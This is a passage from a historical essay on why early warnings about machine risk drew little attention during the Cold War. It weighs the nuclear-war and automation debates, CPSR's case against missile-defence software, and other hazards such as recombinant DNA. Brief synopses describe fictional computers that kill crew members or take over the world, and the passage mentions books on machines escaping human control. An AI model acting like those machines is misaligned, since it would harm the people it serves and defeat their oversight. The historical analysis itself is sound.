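Many other people also worried that the machinery of nuclear war might get out of control. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) argued that the bomb affected how people thought about machines more than any other military technology did. When bombers carried the weapons, a president had two or three hours to call the bombers back. Missiles left only a few minutes to decide and could not be recalled. In Pomona, California, test launches opened automatic garage doors, and residents worried that opening one might launch a missile.

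Novelists and film-makers took up this fear, but they disagreed about what goes wrong:

| Story | What happens | Does the machine do what its makers told it to do? |
|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Safe* (novel 1962, film 1964) | A small part burns out, and the control system sends bombers to Moscow | No, it breaks down |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | One general orders an attack, which sets off an automatic doomsday device | Yes, and nobody can switch it off |
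| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A spaceship's computer kills members of the crew who might endanger the mission | Partly |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A computer in charge of American missiles takes over the world | Yes, but it keeps the peace by ruling people |

Better parts and more checks would remedy the problem in *Fail-Safe*, but they would not help with Wiener's machine, which works perfectly and follows a bad rule. *Colossus* is much closer to what he meant, because its makers want a machine that will prevent war and the one they build does prevent it.

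Fear of nuclear war helped bring machine risk into the cinema by giving film-makers a plot in which a computer could plausibly be dangerous. More people probably learned about the idea from *Colossus* than from *Science*. But the computer in the film has power over people because it controls missiles, and the obvious lesson is to keep computers away from missiles. A viewer could accept that lesson and still see no danger in a computer that runs a factory.

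Social critics also used the language of machines out of control, but with a different meaning. Hong describes how the writer Lewis Mumford warned of a "megamachine", a whole society run by technical experts and bureaucrats. Mumford wanted people to disobey it and to cut the system back until they had real choices. His readers learned to worry about machines and control, but in a system made up largely of people.

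### Where scientists organised

Scientists of this period did start organisations to deal with dangerous technology. In 1945, veterans of the project that built the atomic bomb founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy. In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the conferences continued for decades.

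These organisations were concerned mainly with the bomb. The contents page printed with Oppenheimer's *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), from the monthly magazine of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, suggests their interests. It lists essays on physics and on the social responsibility of scientists, along with articles on atomic energy in the news, atomic energy at the United Nations, Dutch opinions on atomic energy, the patent problems of the Atomic Energy Commission, and what the atomic scientists should do now.

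The members were largely physicists, and they organised because they or their colleagues had built the weapon. If there had been no bomb, most of them would probably have gone back to physics rather than campaigned about computers.

Computer scientists are a better test, and they organised much later. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto began an email discussion about nuclear war that grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Severo Ornstein, one of its founders, was an engineer who had helped build the network that preceded the internet.

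CPSR's members had good reason to worry about computers. In November 1979, data from a training exercise had appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack. The following June, a faulty chip produced more false warnings. The members feared that the United States might adopt a policy of launching its missiles on a computer's warning, before any Soviet warhead had landed.

### The case against missile-defence software

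President Reagan's March 1983 proposal for a system to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Computers would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check the results, all within minutes. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against relying on software to do this. Much of its case came from David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from a government advisory panel on the project in 1985 and published his reasons.

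Parnas began by explaining why software is harder to test than other engineered products. A bridge that can carry 20 tonnes can also carry 19, so engineers can test a few loads and be confident about those in between. But a program may handle 19 targets and 21 targets correctly and fail at 20 because of one mistaken line. Large programs have too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

In practice, programs become reliable because people use them, find the errors and correct them. Nobody could do this with missile defence software, since its first real use would be in a nuclear war. Programmers could test it only on simulated attacks they had thought of, and the Soviet Union would be trying to surprise them. They would have no time to correct an error during the battle.

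Parnas argued that even if someone could write the program, nobody could have good reason to trust it, so the country could not safely give up any of its other protection.

Brian Cantwell Smith, another computer scientist active in CPSR, argued that even when mathematicians can prove that a program meets its specification, the proof cannot show that the specification is based on a correct model of the world. His example was a radar station in Greenland that reported a massive missile attack in October 1960. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the system's model did not include.

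A government study group that supported missile defence suggested dividing the system into many parts that could operate almost independently, so that one error would not disable all of it. Other supporters argued that even a defence that let some missiles through would make the Soviet Union less certain of success and therefore less likely to attack. This second argument is a fairly strong reply to Parnas if the aim is deterrence, but a weak one if the aim is to protect cities.

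Several of CPSR's arguments resemble Wiener's. He too had pointed out that nobody can practise nuclear war and that people may be too slow to correct a machine. The gap Smith described between a specification and the world is similar to the gap Wiener described between the rule for winning a war game and what the country wants.

CPSR was mainly worried about machines that were less capable than their promoters believed. In 1984 it criticised a Pentagon programme for military artificial intelligence, arguing that such systems could not cope with unexpected situations. Wiener's machine, by contrast, is dangerous partly because it copes so well. Campaigners who spent the 1980s telling Congress that computers were brittle and unintelligent would have found it awkward to warn that they might also outwit people.

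In 1987 CPSR members named a new award for social responsibility in computing after Wiener, and Parnas was its first recipient. They honoured Wiener as a scientist with a conscience, much as readers of *The Atlantic Monthly* had known him forty years earlier.

CPSR's work after the Cold War is some of the best evidence on crowding out. Its members were computer experts who already worried about machines and control, and their main issue had suddenly become less urgent. If nuclear war had been keeping machine risk off their agenda, machine risk should have been among the first subjects they took up. Instead, they worked mostly on privacy, civil liberties online and computers in the workplace. A defender of crowding out can say that these new issues then displaced machine risk, but in that case removing nuclear war would not have been enough to bring it attention.

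### Wiener's letter to the car workers' union

Wiener began his campaign about automation by privately approaching trade unions. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) reproduces his August 1949 letter to the head of the United Automobile Workers. A large company had asked for his advice on automatic control machinery, and he had refused.

Wiener told Reuther that he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers. The computer would turn shafts that worked the machinery, and other sensors would send the shafts' positions back to it so that it could correct itself. With a different program, the same equipment could do a different job. Wiener thought this would lead to car assembly lines without employees. He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years,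 or mass unemployment within two years if a war forced industry to replace workers who had joined the forces.

Wiener suggested to Reuther that the union could either help to produce the machines and keep the profits for an organisation that served labour, or try to suppress the idea completely. He promised to support either course.

In the letter, workers lose their jobs because the machines work exactly as their owners intend. The letter contains nothing about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Wiener's essay for *The New York Times* in the same year had a similar emphasis in places. In a passage that Markoff quoted, Wiener warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

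Wiener's approach to the unions achieved little. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* describes him as frustrated by the experience and convinced that labour leaders took a narrow view of what was coming. The union had more immediate concerns. In the month of his letter, the front page of its newspaper, United Automobile Worker (1949), reported a record strike vote at Ford. The next month, the paper's main news was whether Ford would negotiate, along with a rally about pensions.

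Urgent business may well have kept union leaders from planning for job losses ten years away, even though unemployment was a central union concern. If Wiener could not get them to plan for that, he had little chance of interesting them in machines with the wrong goals.

### The Triple Revolution

Fifteen years later the subject was fashionable. In March 1964 a group of 34 writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). It described upheavals in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for the combination of computers with automatic machinery, and most of it was about cybernation.

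The committee argued that machines could now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Most people could buy goods only if they had jobs, so as jobs disappeared, goods would go unsold while millions stayed poor. Official figures put unemployment at 5.5 percent, or about 4 million people. The committee thought the true number was more than 8 million, because many had given up looking for work.

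Its main proposal was to give every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. For the transition, it recommended public works, up to a million new homes a year, and training for an extra 100,000 teachers annually.

Some of the committee's sentences come surprisingly close to describing machine risk. It wrote that cybernation was reorganising society "to meet its own needs", and that Americans only assumed they had these revolutions under control. It also suggested that the government use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. Someone worried about machine risk might have wanted that kind of licensing system for computers.

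The committee meant to use it to reduce hardship among workers, however, and otherwise wanted to encourage cybernation, which it expected to produce the wealth to end poverty. When people redefine a danger, they may also reverse the policy. If they see the problem as how to share what machines produce, they have reason to want faster progress in machines.

A White House lawyer replied to the memorandum within weeks, and Modern Age reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines carried stories or editorials about it within a year. The Vietnam War was not yet the dominant issue, but the memorandum still competed with plenty of other news, including the civil rights struggle. A strange and alarming claim about computers could therefore get wide public attention in 1964 when it concerned jobs.

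### The commission of 1966

That summer Congress created a national commission on automation. The question of automation went to the labour committees. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a July hearing of the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, includes letters from the president of the machinists' union, the chairman of an aircraft company and a professor of labour relations.

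Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, were among the 14 members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Congress asked the commission to look ten years ahead. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in the introduction to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), that the commission had not tried to deal with the distant future.

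Bowen also listed the fears that technology had recently raised: annihilation by the bomb, damage to the environment, harm to people's personalities from life in an industrial civilisation, and unemployment, which he thought was perhaps the main reason for the commission's existence. He didn't mention losing control of machines, though Wiener's article had come out six years earlier and Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine the year before.

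The ten-year limit would have excluded Good's machine anyway. Studies for the commission found that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect. The members concluded that most technologies that would matter by 1976 were already easy to identify. Focusing on known technologies was a sensible way to forecast jobs, but it left out any danger from machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

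The commission's main finding was that slow growth in demand, not automation, had caused the high unemployment since the Korean War. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". If the labour force grows by 1.5 percent a year, output per hour grows by 2.8 percent, and average working hours shrink by 0.3 percent, total output has to grow by 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

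In 1966 the members rejected the view that machines would soon make paid work obsolete, and complained that it "diverts attention from the real problems", which they saw as poor schools, discrimination and declining regions. Critics of extinction warnings likewise complained in 2023 that the warnings drew attention away from real problems.

They did recommend a permanent national body of private citizens to watch social change, forecast trends and suggest policies. This could have been useful for machine risk, since such a body might eventually have asked what very capable computers would do. One of them, Philip Sporn, objected strongly that an official body of this kind was incompatible with a free society.

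### What happened when unemployment fell

The commission finished its work as its subject was losing urgency. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent when Johnson signed the law in August 1964 to 3.8 percent when the report appeared in February 1966, according to the Conversable Economist (2014). Bowen noted that people had begun to worry about inflation instead.

Critics used the same figures against the Triple Revolution. An article in The New York Review of Books pointed out that the committee had relied on continuing high unemployment as visible proof of its claims, and that unemployment had dropped below 5 percent for the first time since 1957. In a reply in the same publication, a defender argued that organisations had needed ten years to learn how to use computers and that few used them well yet, so past averages were a poor guide to the future.

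The sharpest criticism of the commission came in December 1966, from a reviewer in The New York Review of Books who compared workers with horses. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910. The reviewer argued that a commission on horses a few years earlier would have seen their numbers growing steadily and recommended keeping demand high enough to employ them all. Cars and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. Even this reviewer, who took the long-term danger seriously, concluded that the real issue was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

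By the 1970s many economists considered the argument settled. In Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now*, the economist Larry Summers recalled that the "smart people" of that decade, such as Robert Solow, a former member of the commission, had dismissed the fear of technological unemployment.

The fading of the automation debate gives another rough test of crowding out, since machine risk might have gained attention with one large rival gone. Good proposed his association in 1970, soon after the debate had died down, and no association followed. The test is weak because the Vietnam War, inflation and pollution were all taking up more attention by then. But the result is consistent with the absorption explanation, under which the warning could fade along with the debate that had carried it.

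Falling unemployment was evidence against the claim that computers would abolish work, but it had no bearing on whether people could control a very capable machine. Anyone who thought of both concerns as "the dangers of automation" could easily conclude that events had disproved both.

### The strongest case for displacement

Machine risk depended on a handful of people, so it could be badly neglected if even a few were busy with other causes. Several people who could have promoted it worked on nuclear war or automation instead. Gerard Piel, who signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, published *Scientific American* and could have commissioned articles on the control of machines. Other signers included Louis Fein, a computer consultant, and Linus Pauling, a chemist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize and knew how to organise scientists. In the 1980s Terry Winograd, who had written one of the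 most admired programs in artificial intelligence, was a leader of CPSR.

The memorandum also suggests that its signers put peace ahead of automation. They called peace "the supreme issue" and wanted to settle the problem of cybernation partly so that the country could discuss peace reasonably. The memorandum describes at least four of the 34 signers as peace prize winners or officials of peace organisations, and two as consultants on computers or automation.

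People who neglected machine risk need not have been distracted or careless. According to Hong, President Kennedy privately put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis of 1962 at one in five, and his defence secretary later recalled an estimate of one in fifty. Someone who fully accepted Wiener's argument could still have decided to work on preventing nuclear war, which might kill everyone that year, and leave machine risk for later. If everybody able to work on machine risk had reasoned this way, no one would have worked on it, even without anyone rejecting Wiener's argument.

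The documents give reasons to doubt this version of the crowding-out explanation, though it is more plausible than the one about newspaper space. None of these people is on record as wanting to work on machine risk but lacking the time. Piel and Pauling may never have thought of it as a separate problem. Winograd had become sceptical about what artificial intelligence could achieve, which is a reason to neglect machine risk even if he had the time.

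Wiener does not fit this explanation well either. Heims mentions that around 1954 he was occupied with a lecture tour of India, a second volume of autobiography, the mathematics of brain waves, devices to replace lost senses, and quantum theory. Mathematics and writing seem to have taken far more of his time than campaigns did. He also avoided government money and did not identify with any political or social group. He resigned from the National Academy of Sciences to protect his independence, so he was unlikely to found an association, whatever else was in the news.

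Scientists also learned how to organise by campaigning for these same causes. Before the bomb, they had little precedent for forming permanent groups to warn the public about their own work. If nuclear weapons had never existed, Wiener would have had less competition for attention, but Good might not have thought to propose an association.

### The case for absorption, and a limit to it

On the other reading, these causes gave Wiener and his ideas an audience that he could not have found alone, but changed what the audience heard. The changes are easiest to see side by side:

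| Document | The danger | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's letter to Reuther, 1949 | Factories without employees | Unions produce the machines, or suppress them |
| Wiener's article in *Science*, 1960 | A fast machine follows a badly chosen rule | Be sure of the purpose before starting the machine |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | People lose their incomes along with their jobs | An income as a right, and public works |
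| The commission's report, 1966 | Demand grows too slowly, and some workers lose their jobs | Government spending, public jobs and an income floor |
| CPSR's campaign, 1980s | Unreliable software starts or loses a nuclear war | Do not rely on it |

The sponsors of the discussion had reasons to prefer their own definitions of the situation, as Hilgartner and Bosk would expect when rival accounts compete. Union leaders could bargain over jobs and Congress could spend money on them, but neither could do much about a badly chosen rule in a machine that did not exist.

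Researchers, too, often thought about computers in terms of work. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, traced early artificial intelligence partly to attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations. If this is right, the people building these systems were part of the automation debate from the beginning and had little reason to see control of the machines as a separate subject.

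Absorption explains the nuclear case better than the automation case. CPSR's arguments and the plot of *Colossus* contain recognisable parts of Wiener's warning about the purposes given to machines. *The Triple Revolution* contains very little of it, and the commission's report apparently none. Wiener had also warned about unemployment, and nobody had to reinterpret that warning to make it about jobs. It is more accurate to say that the unemployment warning succeeded for a time, while the one about purposes, which came later and concerned a more distant danger, did not.

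A cause with a large audience could still meet with ridicule. Ludwig (1966) complained that Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear strategist, had accused automation's critics of "a competition in ominousness". Wohlstetter had also attacked scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons, because hardly any had studied military operations. Anyone who linked machine risk to either cause would have gained that cause's opponents as well as its supporters.

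### Samuel's rejection

Samuel thought Wiener was wrong, and his reply is hard to explain by a shortage of attention. He had read Wiener's article, knew the checkers program better than anyone, and answered within about four months. *Science* published both the article and the reply.

In the extract that Today in Science History reprints, he went further than the claim that a machine only does what people have put into it. He wrote that a machine cannot act until somebody has told it how to proceed, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

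The choice leaves out Wiener's machine that faithfully follows a badly chosen rule. Samuel nearly conceded this when he allowed that a machine may derive "subsidiary intentions" from its programmer's. Suppose the owner of the bottle factory asks for maximum output, and the machine derives the intention of buying all the glass it can. The owner goes bankrupt, even though no magic is involved and the machine has no will of its own.

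So Samuel rejected Wiener's warning on its merits, but he did not refute it well. He was no more sympathetic two decades later, around 1981, when he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He also noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist, which judged the whole warning by the part about factories.

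In the 1952 paper that Samuel preferred, Wiener had said that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will, "but merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The war machine he described in 1960 also has no independent will, and carries out a foolish instruction. Wiener had added learning and speed, which make a foolish instruction harder to notice in time.

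Samuel explained why the earlier paper was out of date. Wiener had been complacent in 1952 partly because he believed that computers would always be much simpler than brains, and he had not foreseen chips that were expected to hold a million circuit elements per square centimetre. This was a reason to take the later warning more seriously, but Samuel did not draw that conclusion.

The automation debate may have affected his judgement. He worked for IBM when he wrote the 1960 reply, and the company was then trying to reassure customers and the public about electronic brains. Yet he held the same opinion long afterwards, so he probably believed what he wrote.

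Samuel was only one expert, and the computer scientists in Michie's poll were divided. Still, his reply is a clear case of the warning reaching the right person and failing to persuade him for reasons unrelated to nuclear war.

### What the archives could settle

Published documents rarely record what someone decided not to print, fund or join, and the displacement of one issue by another consists largely of such decisions. A historian could read everything Pauling published and still not know whether he had considered a campaign about computers and given it up for lack of time.

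Editors' files would be the most useful source on the press. If a magazine editor turned down an article on the control of machines and wrote that the issue was already full of articles about Berlin and the bomb, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. A request to say more about jobs would be evidence of absorption, and a remark that the idea sounded like science fiction would support the weak-claim explanation. *Science* may also have kept letters about Wiener's article, which would show whether other readers agreed with Samuel.

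The refusals of foundations and government agencies would be equally valuable evidence. Competition for money mattered if they refused proposals to study the control of intelligent machines in favour of work on arms control, but if they received no such proposals, no research was lost to competition at that stage. A historian would need the full list of applications, because a few colourful refusals would not show how common refusals were.

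Wiener's letters could show how he spent his time and what people asked of him. MIT keeps his papers. According to dusan (2013), in *Norbert Wiener*, the essay for *The New York Times* lay in the archive for nearly 64 years, until an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper found it in December 2012. The scanned typescript of Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949) is labelled the third version.

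Sorting his invitations after 1960 by subject, and comparing those he accepted with those he declined, would help test the displacement explanation. The explanation would be much stronger if people often asked him to speak about machines with the wrong goals and he was too busy with other causes. If they mostly asked about jobs, there was little demand for his warning about goals to begin with. The letters might also show whether anyone offered to help him start an organisation, and how he replied.

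## Comparisons with other hazards and other periods

Machine risk was one of several new dangers that scientists warned about during the Cold War. If competition for attention caused its neglect, other hazards that were new and hard to see should have been neglected too, and machine risk should have received more attention when the largest competing concerns faded. Both predictions can be roughly checked against the historical record.

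### Environmental concern as a newcomer

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, about the damage that pesticides do to wildlife and people, came out in late September 1962, less than a month before the Cuban missile crisis began. This was a bad time to raise a new concern, but the book became a bestseller, and by the following May President Kennedy's science advisers had published a report on pesticides. Carson also made use of the competing issue of nuclear weapons by comparing pesticides to fallout from bomb tests, which her readers already knew was invisible and built up in the body.

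The environment became a public problem gradually, not through one book about one class of chemicals. *Constructing a Social Problem* (Schoenfeld, Meier and Griffin, 1979) uses indexes of newspapers, magazines and books to trace when people began to use the word "environment" in its modern sense. A wildlife ecologist put "environmental" in the title of a textbook in 1959. The word reached a government report in 1962, university committees in 1966 and bills in Congress in 1967, the year campaigners founded the Environmental Defense Fund. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their plans.

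Daily newspapers were slow to treat the environment as one problem. *The New York Times* did not name an environmental reporter until the middle of 1969, and newspapers generally overlooked the Act on its way through Congress. They did cover pollution, and the *Milwaukee Journal* won a Pulitzer prize for its 1966 series on Wisconsin's dirty waterways, but reporters treated rivers, pesticides and parks as separate stories. The federal government moved sooner, creating in the 1960s nine of the 15 new environmental organisations that Peters and Hogwood counted up to 1982.

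This order of events weakens the crowding-out explanation as it applies to newspaper space. Environmentalists persuaded one another first, then officials, and only then editors. Wiener had magazine coverage from the start, but no group of colleagues supported him and no official had taken up his cause.

The environmentalists also had a name for their problem. Under "conservation", the main index to American magazines referred readers to forests, soil, wildlife and so on, each of which had its own agency in Washington. "Environment" covered all of these and cities as well. Machine risk had no such word, and Wiener's 1960 warning about it, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the name of a rival issue in its title.

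Schoenfeld and colleagues thought the most effective environmental message of the century was the view of the earth from the moon. This is their judgement, not a measured effect, and other scholars they cite credited the Santa Barbara oil spill of 1969 or Earth Day. Pollution is a poor comparison for machine risk because people could see oil on a beach and smell the smog. Its rise in Gallup's polls between 1965 and 1970 does show, more narrowly, that the public agenda still had room for a new issue during the Vietnam War and the urban riots.

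### Good's association

The surge of interest in the environment may also have helped machine risk get into print. Good published his proposal for an association in an environmental journal that began in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day, and that journal might not have existed without the surge.

Good's proposal to found an organization was a small part of a 13-page survey of computing, and a reader could have missed it. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which did not exist yet, and expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also described many likely applications of computers and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", in which they would help countries to cooperate.

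Environmental journals were also an odd place to recruit. The people best able to staff such an association worked on computers, and presumably few of them looked there for articles about their own field. More space for environmental subjects therefore helped Good publish but did little to help him find members.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining genes from different organisms, is a much closer match. When they first worried about it, the hazard was speculative and had no victims.

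In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg could not rule this out and postponed the experiment.

Two years later, other researchers in California made gene splicing simple enough for many laboratories to attempt. Scientists at a conference in the summer of 1973 voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and Berg formed a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The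 signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider guidelines and called for an international meeting.

The letter appeared two weeks before President Nixon resigned, when the news was exceptionally crowded, but newspapers still reported the scientists' request.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to replace the pause with a scale on which riskier experiments needed stronger containment. The containment was partly physical, ranging from ordinary care at the bench to sealed laboratories, and partly biological, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings about a planned laboratory at Harvard. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than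 a dozen bills. None became law, partly because many biologists had begun to think the danger smaller than they had feared and lobbied against them. The NIH later relaxed its rules.

Within six years of a telephone call, a speculative danger had reached a major journal, a federal agency, a city council and Congress. Fear of nuclear war had faded by the 1970s, which on the crowding-out view would have made it easier for other dangers to get attention. But machine risk had the same opportunity in those years, and nobody took up Good's proposal.

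The cases also differ in ways unrelated to competition for attention. Berg could have done his experiment within months, whereas Good's machine was decades away. The people who warned about recombinant DNA were doing the research themselves, and Berg had given up an experiment of his own. Wiener was an outsider to the checkers program, and the engineer who had written it wrote in *Science* that Wiener was wrong.

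Above all, the biologists could say what they wanted people to do. A laboratory could read the letter and stop two kinds of experiment the same day. The NIH funded much of the research, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The Defense Department similarly funded computing research and could in principle have attached conditions to its money, but nobody knew what the conditions should be. Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine is sensible, but an inspector could not have checked whether a laboratory was following it.

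### Nuclear winter and asteroid impacts

The danger of nuclear winter was even more theoretical than that of recombinant DNA. In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze the land for months after a nuclear war. Their evidence was a computer model, supported by what scientists knew about volcanoes and dust storms on Mars. Nothing had happened that year to illustrate the danger, but Sagan had already described it in a Sunday magazine with millions of readers, and by 1985 the Pentagon had sent Congress a report on it.

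Nuclear winter gained attention because of nuclear war, the issue that supposedly crowded out machine risk. People were already frightened of nuclear war, campaigners were organised, and Sagan could propose a remedy in their terms, cutting arsenals below the number of warheads that might bring on the cold. He was also among the best-known scientists in America. This shows that a large issue can draw attention to a related claim, much as Djerf-Pierre found with environmental news in Sweden. Wiener's claim about a war machine was also related to nuclear war, but it had no famous sponsor who kept returning to it and no warhead threshold to debate.

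Asteroids took longer to attract attention. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued from a layer of the metal iridium in ancient rocks that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. A small group of astronomers began to ask how likely another impact was. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study the problem, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years.

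Research on the asteroid hazard did benefit from the end of the Cold War. Some American weapons scientists, whose old mission was shrinking, attended a 1992 workshop at Los Alamos on how to deflect an asteroid, possibly with nuclear explosives. They could apply their skills to this problem almost unchanged, whereas a missile designer who wanted to work on machine risk would have had to learn a new field.

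The main differences are as follows:

| Hazard | What already existed | Triggering event | Scientists who organised | What people could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, 1962–70 | Pesticides, smog, oil wells | Oil spill off Santa Barbara | Ecologists, with campaign groups | Bans, and studies of environmental effects |
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–77 | Gene splicing | No accident, only a planned experiment | The biologists doing the work | A pause, then levels of containment |
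| Nuclear winter, 1983–85 | Nuclear arsenals | None | Atmospheric and planetary scientists | Fewer warheads |
| Asteroids, 1980–98 | Asteroids, and telescopes to find them | A comet hitting Jupiter | A small group of astronomers | A search with a numerical target |
| Machine risk, 1960–80 | A program that played checkers | None | None | Care in choosing purposes, and an association |

Ungar and Downs both emphasised dramatic events, but concerns about recombinant DNA and nuclear winter reached officials without an accident. The hazards that gained attention all had organised scientists behind them and a request that somebody in power could grant. Machine risk had neither, and less competition from other news would not have supplied them.

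The four cases show that remote technical dangers could attract attention during the Cold War. They are too few to prove much more, particularly since people remember them because they attracted attention. Other speculative hazards may have been neglected in the same years because other concerns took up the available attention.

### When fear of nuclear war fell after 1963

Nuclear war did not hold the public's attention continuously either. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), described how quickly Americans stopped talking about the bomb after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing weapons in the open air. According to Boyer, 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the most urgent national problem in 1959. By 1964 the figure was 16 percent, and the subject soon disappeared from the lists. (Pollsters in those years tended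 to group answers about war, peace and foreign affairs, so the earlier number probably includes more than fear of the bomb.)

The arsenals kept growing, so attention changed more than the danger did. The change in attention also had nothing to do with computers. Both facts make it a fairly good test of the crowding-out explanation, which predicts that machine risk would gain attention from 1964 onward.

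Attention to machine risk seems to have increased at first. *U.S. News & World Report* interviewed Wiener about machines smarter than men in February 1964, and *Fortune* asked that October whether the computer would outwit man. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine followed in 1965. Supporters of the crowding-out explanation usually give these dates too little weight.

The automation debate is a rival explanation for the articles. It was also at its height in 1964, after several years of high unemployment, and gave editors a reason to write about computers regardless of the nuclear threat. Lee had found unease about thinking machines in May 1963, before the treaty, so the interest did not begin when nuclear fear fell. The burst of articles did not lead anyone to form an organisation.

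Boyer himself gave competition only a modest role in the decline. The one competing issue he listed was the Vietnam War, which drew away many of the activists who had campaigned against the bomb. His other explanations were that people believed the treaty had reduced the risk, that underground tests were out of sight, that the peaceful uses of atomic energy had improved its image, and that deterrence theory was both complicated and comforting.

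The Vietnam War partly supports the crowding-out explanation, because it may have taken up the attention freed by declining fear of nuclear war before machine risk could receive any. But if another issue would always have taken that attention, nuclear war was not what kept machine risk from receiving it. Fear of nuclear war was too weak to explain much about the neglect of other issues from about 1964 until the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, a period covering well over a third of the time between Wiener's article and the founding of the Singularity Institute.

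### When the Cold War ended

The fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s and faded again as the Cold War ended, and other issues then received the attention it had drawn. Machine risk was discussed in a few new papers and on the extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991, but *The New York Times* wrote less and less about AI until 1995.

Meadows (1995), by Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, described two rounds of media interest in the environment. The first followed Earth Day in 1970 and lasted almost a decade. The second began in the hot summer of 1988, and stories of a backlash had started by 1991. Around 1986, a reporter asked her where all the environmentalists had gone, and she replied that they had been there all along. Environmentalists were still working when media attention returned, whereas almost nobody was working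 on machine risk in 1991.

Domestic problems then became the public's main concerns. Health care rose sharply on Gallup's list of the most important problems in 1993 and 1994, when President Clinton was trying to reform it, and dropped once it left the news. By May 2001, the leading answers were energy, the economy, education, moral decline and crime. In the five polls Gallup listed, fear of war never passed 2 percent, and the category "advancement of computers/technology" never reached half of one percent.

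These polls are informative because they come from an unusually calm period. In February 1999, 71 percent of Americans told Gallup that they were satisfied with the way things were going, the highest share it had recorded, compared with 14 percent in June 1992. Gallup also accepted several answers from each person, more than the usual description of the question implies, so the totals came to between 125 and 141 percent. If other problems had been crowding machine risk off the list, some people should have named it by then.

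Concern about machine risk arguably did appear at the end of that calm period, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The absence of a war may have helped, but the institute came from a small group of enthusiasts who had met online, and better computers and the internet explain its founding at least as well.

New issues could still gain attention, including problems with computers. Energy rose from 3 to 21 percent in one month in spring 2001, as fuel prices climbed and power ran short. A few years earlier, the Senate had set up a special committee on the year 2000 problem, the fear that programs storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Like machine risk, that danger was in the future and had hardly any victims. But it had a fixed date, programmers already knew how to fix it, and every company could check its own systems for the fault.

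### AI on a crowded agenda

The reverse happened in 2014 and 2015, when concern about AI risk grew despite competing crises. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, the Islamic State seized much of Iraq, and Ebola spread in West Africa. That same year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far cleverer than people might escape control, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk gave similar warnings. In January 2015 thousands of researchers and others began signing an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for research.

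Attention to machine risk began to rise more sharply when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and American inflation had reached 9.1 percent in June, but the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI still made news around the world.

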